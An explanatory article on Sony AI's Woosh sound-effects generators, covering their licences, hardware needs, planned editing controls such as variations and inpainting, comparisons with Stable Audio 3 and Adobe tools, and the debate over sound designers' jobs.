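Anyone can download the public version of Woosh for research, study or a hobby. A studio that wants to use Woosh on paid work has to license the private version from Sony AI. The public version also lacks most of the controls that sound designers have asked for. It generates new sounds from text or video, but has no ready-made way to alter an existing sound.

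### The licences

Hadjeres and colleagues released most of the code under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. The code for the two video-to-audio models is partly adapted from MMAudio and MotionFormer, another open project, and is under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The weights are under CC-BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy, share and change a work for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. The code can't generate anything without weights, so the non-commercial restriction applies to most users.

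The rules for using the generated sounds are less clear. AEmotionStudio tells users of its mirror that the sounds inherit the non-commercial limit and can't be used in commercial products, paid releases or client work. Sony AI's repository contains no such statement, and the Creative Commons licence, which dates from 2013, has no clause on what a model generates.

This uncertainty makes little difference to a studio, because running Woosh means copying its weights onto a computer, and the licence allows copying only for non-commercial purposes. A studio that used Woosh on a paid game would probably break the terms whether or not they restrict the sounds themselves. It matters more to a student who makes a film with Woosh for a course and later decides to sell it. On AEmotionStudio's reading, the student would have to replace the sounds before selling the film.

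Hadjeres and colleagues ask readers interested in the private version to contact Marc Ferras or Hakim Missoum. Its web page has sound samples but no price or terms. In Sony AI's announcement, Missoum says the public release "prepares the ground" for a professional model. He also told GamesBeat that the public version could itself become a commercial tool with more work. Sony AI can change the licence on its own weights, but some customers might still object to the YouTube material in the training data.

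### Running and changing the models

Installing Woosh takes a few typed commands. Hadjeres and colleagues provide no setup for the graphics processors in Macs, which are common in audio work, and give no memory requirement. The text encoder, text-to-audio generator and autoencoder have 913 million parameters in total, which would take about 3.7 gigabytes at 32 bits each. A graphics card with 8 gigabytes should be enough, though the program also needs some working memory. The generation times in *Stable Audio 3* are for a data-centre processor, so a home computer will probably be slower.

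People who would rather not type commands can run Woosh-DFlow in one user's browser demo on Hugging Face, which needs no installation, or use the ComfyUI add-on. The add-on's results may differ from those in the technical report because its settings differ from the ones Sony AI tested. For Woosh-Flow, a third-party page about the add-on lists 50 steps and a guidance scale of 4.5, while Sony AI used an adaptive solver and a guidance scale of 7.

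Changing the models is harder than running them. The licence allows non-commercial retraining, but Sony AI released only the code for generating sounds, so researchers have to write their own training code from the description in the technical report.

Stability AI did release its training code for Stable Audio 3, and other researchers have used it. *Adapting a Latent Audio Diffusion Model to Historical Guqin Recordings* (2026) describes adapting the medium model to old recordings of the guqin, a Chinese zither. The researchers mainly wanted the model to continue a recording from its opening, so they raised the share of training examples for that task from 10% to 60%.

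As of early December 2026, no published model seems to build on Woosh. *AutoSynth* uses Woosh-Flow's output but doesn't build on the model. *FoleyForge* (Morais, Flores García and colleagues, 2026), from Adobe and New York University, describes a sound-effects editor that does several things Sony AI plans for Woosh. The editor is built on Adobe's Sketch2Sound model, and the paper doesn't cite Woosh.

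### What sound designers asked for

In Sony AI's announcement, Missoum says designers mainly wanted "more control; more intuitive control". Ferras adds that models that simply turn text into sound can feel like a gimmick, and doubts that professionals will use them. The public Woosh-Flow works this way, taking a prompt and returning a clip.

Morais and colleagues explain that a designer usually refines one sound at a time until it fits the picture, with requests such as "make the punch heavier". With a text-to-audio model, the usual way to make that change is to rewrite the prompt and generate again. The new punch may be heavier, but it will also have a different character and may no longer be in sync with the picture.

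Hadjeres and colleagues list six planned additions and describe in a sentence or two how each could work. They say some already exist inside Sony AI but don't specify which.

### Variations and morphing

To make a variation of a recorded footstep, the program would encode the recording with Woosh-AE and mix the latent with noise, as in training. The generator would start from this mixture instead of pure noise. The share of noise, t, determines how much of the original is kept. In the earlier example with two equally common data values, 2 and −2, suppose the original is 2 and the noise is −1. At t = 0.3, the mixture is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1, and a perfectly trained generator brings it back to 2. At t = 0.9, the mixture is −0.7, and the generator takes it to −2, which represents a completely different sound. A designer would want a value of t in between, where the footstep changes but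 still sounds like the same shoe.

Hadjeres and colleagues also mention inversion, in which the solver runs backwards from the recording to find the noise that would have produced it. The program can then alter that noise slightly and generate a new sound from it.

Morphing uses the same mixture with a new prompt. Desbos and colleagues tried this on two other models, AudioX and AudioLDM, for example by turning a sheep's bleat into a speaking voice. As they added more noise, the similarity between original and result fell from 0.77 to 0.64 for AudioX and from 0.40 to 0.15 for AudioLDM, and the results became more varied.

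Sony AI has released Woosh's encoder and generator, so a programmer could add variations and morphing to the public version without training the model further. This method is crude, though. Morais and colleagues tested it on an Adobe model with 100 subtle edits, and the similarity between the sounds before and after was 0.298, compared with 0.747 for the reference edits. Their own model, FoleyForge, which they trained on 464,000 examples of edits, scored 0.491. In a listening test, 25 people rated how well each followed instructions, and FoleyForge scored 3.22 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the untrained method.

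### Inpainting and loops

Inpainting replaces part of a recording and leaves the rest unchanged. A designer could use it to remove a cough from a recording of a quiet room, or to change the click at the start of a door sound. Hadjeres and colleagues expect inpainting to require a generator trained specifically to fill gaps.

*Stable Audio 3* describes how to train one model for both jobs. The network receives the noise, the prompt, the latent of the original recording with the part to replace set to zero, and a mask that marks each frame as "keep" or "generate". In 80% of the training examples, the mask hides the whole recording, as in ordinary generation. In another 10% it hides one or more stretches, and in the last 10% it hides everything after the opening, so the model also learns to extend a sound.

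Longer gaps are harder to fill, as Desbos and colleagues found with A²SB, NVIDIA's inpainting model. When they raised the maximum gap from one second to two, the Fréchet audio distance rose from 4.74 to 7.57 and the versions became much more alike.

Hadjeres and colleagues suggest making loops by repeating the random noise that Woosh starts from. If the second half of this noise is a copy of the first, Woosh should produce nearly the same sound twice, with a smooth join in the middle. A designer could then cut out one copy and repeat it for as long as a scene needs the sound of rain or an engine. With the current five-second clips, the loop could last only about 2.5 seconds, and listeners might soon notice the repetition.

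### Loudness curves and personalisation

Sony AI also wants designers to be able to draw how a sound's loudness or tone should change over time. A curve for an approaching car, for example, would rise slowly and then drop. The generator could take in the curve through attention or through adaptive layer normalisation, which would use the curve to rescale the network's internal numbers at each moment. Training needs no extra labelling, because software can measure the loudness curve of any recording.

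Results from other models suggest that such a control helps but isn't precise. Switching on a similar control in FoleyForge raised the correlation between the loudness curves of the original and the edited sound from 0.11 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. Sounds with matching loudness curves can also still sound different. When Desbos and colleagues tested T-Foley, a model that takes its timing and loudness from a reference recording, 15 listeners rated the similarity of its output to the reference at only 1.89 out of 5.

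Personalisation would teach the generator one particular sound from a few recordings. Hadjeres and colleagues point to DreamBooth, which trains an image model further on a few pictures of a subject, such as someone's dog, and ties that subject to a rare word. A game studio could do the same with recordings of one creature's growl, then use the word in prompts for that creature growling in a cave or in pain. The researchers also mention TokenVerse, another image method, which is better at separating several concepts in one example.

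### The plug-in

Sony AI is building a plug-in for digital audio workstations, the programs sound designers use to record, arrange and mix. In its announcement, which includes a demo video, the company says the plug-in will offer variations, inpainting and personalisation. Missoum told GamesBeat that the sound quality was already good and that the remaining work was on the tools around the model.

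Sony AI said in its May 2026 roundup that the plug-in was still in development. Neither the plug-in nor a version of Woosh after 1.0.0 seems to have come out by early December. Missoum told GamesBeat that the team was trying to add variations to the public version, so people who don't license the private version may eventually get at least one of the controls.

### Woosh against nine production requirements

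Desbos and colleagues propose nine requirements for software that makes variations of sound effects. Research and sound teams at the game company Ubisoft helped define them. The study tested five models but not Woosh, so the table uses evidence from other sources to compare the public version of Woosh with the requirements.

| Requirement | What the public version of Woosh offers |
|---|---|
| Fidelity and realism | Good: listeners in the *Stable Audio 3* test gave Woosh-Flow 3.45 for quality, but the output is mono and may lack treble |
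| Keeping a sound's identity | No ready-made way to start from an existing recording |
| Diversity without drift | Any number of clips from one prompt; nobody has measured how varied they are |
| Timing | From video only; a text prompt can't set exact times |
| Control of loudness over time | None |
| Controllability | Prompt, guidance scale and random starting noise |
| Changing one part of a sound | None |
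| Robustness | Uncertain: Woosh-CLAP often fails to match professional descriptions with the right sounds |
| Efficiency | Very good: 0.06 seconds per clip with Woosh-DFlow |

Woosh's clearest strength is speed. At 0.06 seconds per clip, Woosh-DFlow could generate 60,000 sounds an hour. The fastest model in the study, ThinkSound, made about 6,000 variations an hour and AudioX made 400. Those models ran on an older processor and had to work from a reference recording, so the real gap is probably smaller.

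The public version is weakest at changing a sound without losing its identity, which is mainly what the study tests. The five models in the study have trouble with this too. Among those that regenerate the whole sound, AudioX did best, and listeners rated its similarity to the reference at 3.37 out of 5. A²SB scored 4.81, but largely because it left most of each recording untouched. Desbos and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every need.

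### What professionals can use instead

Stable Audio 3 is the closest open alternative. It already has inpainting, and its small and medium models run on ordinary computers. *Stable Audio 3* reports that generation takes at most a few seconds on a MacBook Pro. The small sound-effects model generates up to two minutes of stereo audio, and the medium model up to six minutes and 20 seconds. Listeners rated the medium model about the same as Woosh-Flow on short sounds, so a designer loses little or no quality by choosing it.

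Stability AI also released a plug-in first. According to Stability AI's *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio*, it is an early beta for Macs that generates audio directly on a track, and users own what they make and can distribute it freely. The plug-in is aimed mainly at musicians. It matches the session's tempo, and the announcement uses the music programs Ableton Live and Logic Pro as examples. It comes in two common formats, but not the one required by Pro Tools, a standard program for film sound.

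Adobe offers a browser tool, Generate Sound Effects, in its Firefly service. According to TechRadar's *I tested Adobe Firefly's 3 new AI audio tools for creators*, it came out of beta on 20 August 2026 and makes effects to match the action and timing of a video. The reviewer, Steve Clark, thought the new audio tools were aimed at marketers and content creators. Clark still had to describe the sound in words, and the first prompt, for a sliding whistle, produced four "ear-piercing" results. One short trial shows little about overall quality, but it illustrates why designers want more than a text prompt to work with.

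Sony AI has another tool, Similar Sound Search, that is further along than Woosh. It built the tool with Audiokinetic, a Sony company that makes the game-audio program Wwise (Sony AI, 2025). The tool became available in a beta version of Wwise on 19 August 2025 (Sony AI, *Behind the Sound*, 2025). A designer types a description or supplies a recording, and the software finds similar sounds in a library, regardless of how they are labelled. A search for footsteps in mud might turn up a recording of smashed fruit.

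Similar Sound Search doesn't generate sounds, so it can't help when the library has nothing suitable. But it gives designers recordings made by people, at full length and quality. Unlike Woosh so far, it also runs inside a program that game studios already use.

### The dispute over jobs

In response to worries about lost work, Sony AI writes that it wants to find out where AI can support the creative process. Ferras told GamesBeat that the aim is "to empower creators and not to replace them". Missoum said the team doesn't want companies to conclude that they no longer need sound designers.

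Ferras also said the technology should help developers make games faster and, hopefully, at lower cost. The worry arises because a studio can use the time it saves to make better sound or to pay for fewer hours of work, and Sony AI has no say in which its customers choose.

The effects could also vary within the profession. A designer who needs 20 versions of a footstep might welcome a generator that makes them in seconds, but Foley artists who perform footsteps and recordists who sell them through libraries could lose income to it, and it may have been trained on their recordings.

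Ferras and Missoum hope Woosh will get the kind of welcome that players gave GT Sophy, Sony AI's computer driver for the Gran Turismo racing games. *GamesBeat* notes that Western players have strongly opposed AI that replaces people but like GT Sophy because it improves the game. The comparison is imperfect because software already controlled the opponents in racing games before GT Sophy, whereas people make most of the sounds that Woosh imitates.

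Some evidence suggests that people already publish generated audio as it is. In a survey by Adobe and Berklee College of Music, cited by TechRadar, 32.7% of video creators, musicians and marketers said they use AI-generated music as the final track in published work. The figure covers music, not sound effects, and Adobe sells AI audio tools.

Nobody had used Woosh in production when GamesBeat interviewed the team, so it had probably not affected anyone's job yet. The article doesn't name the studios evaluating it or quote any sound designer who has tried it.
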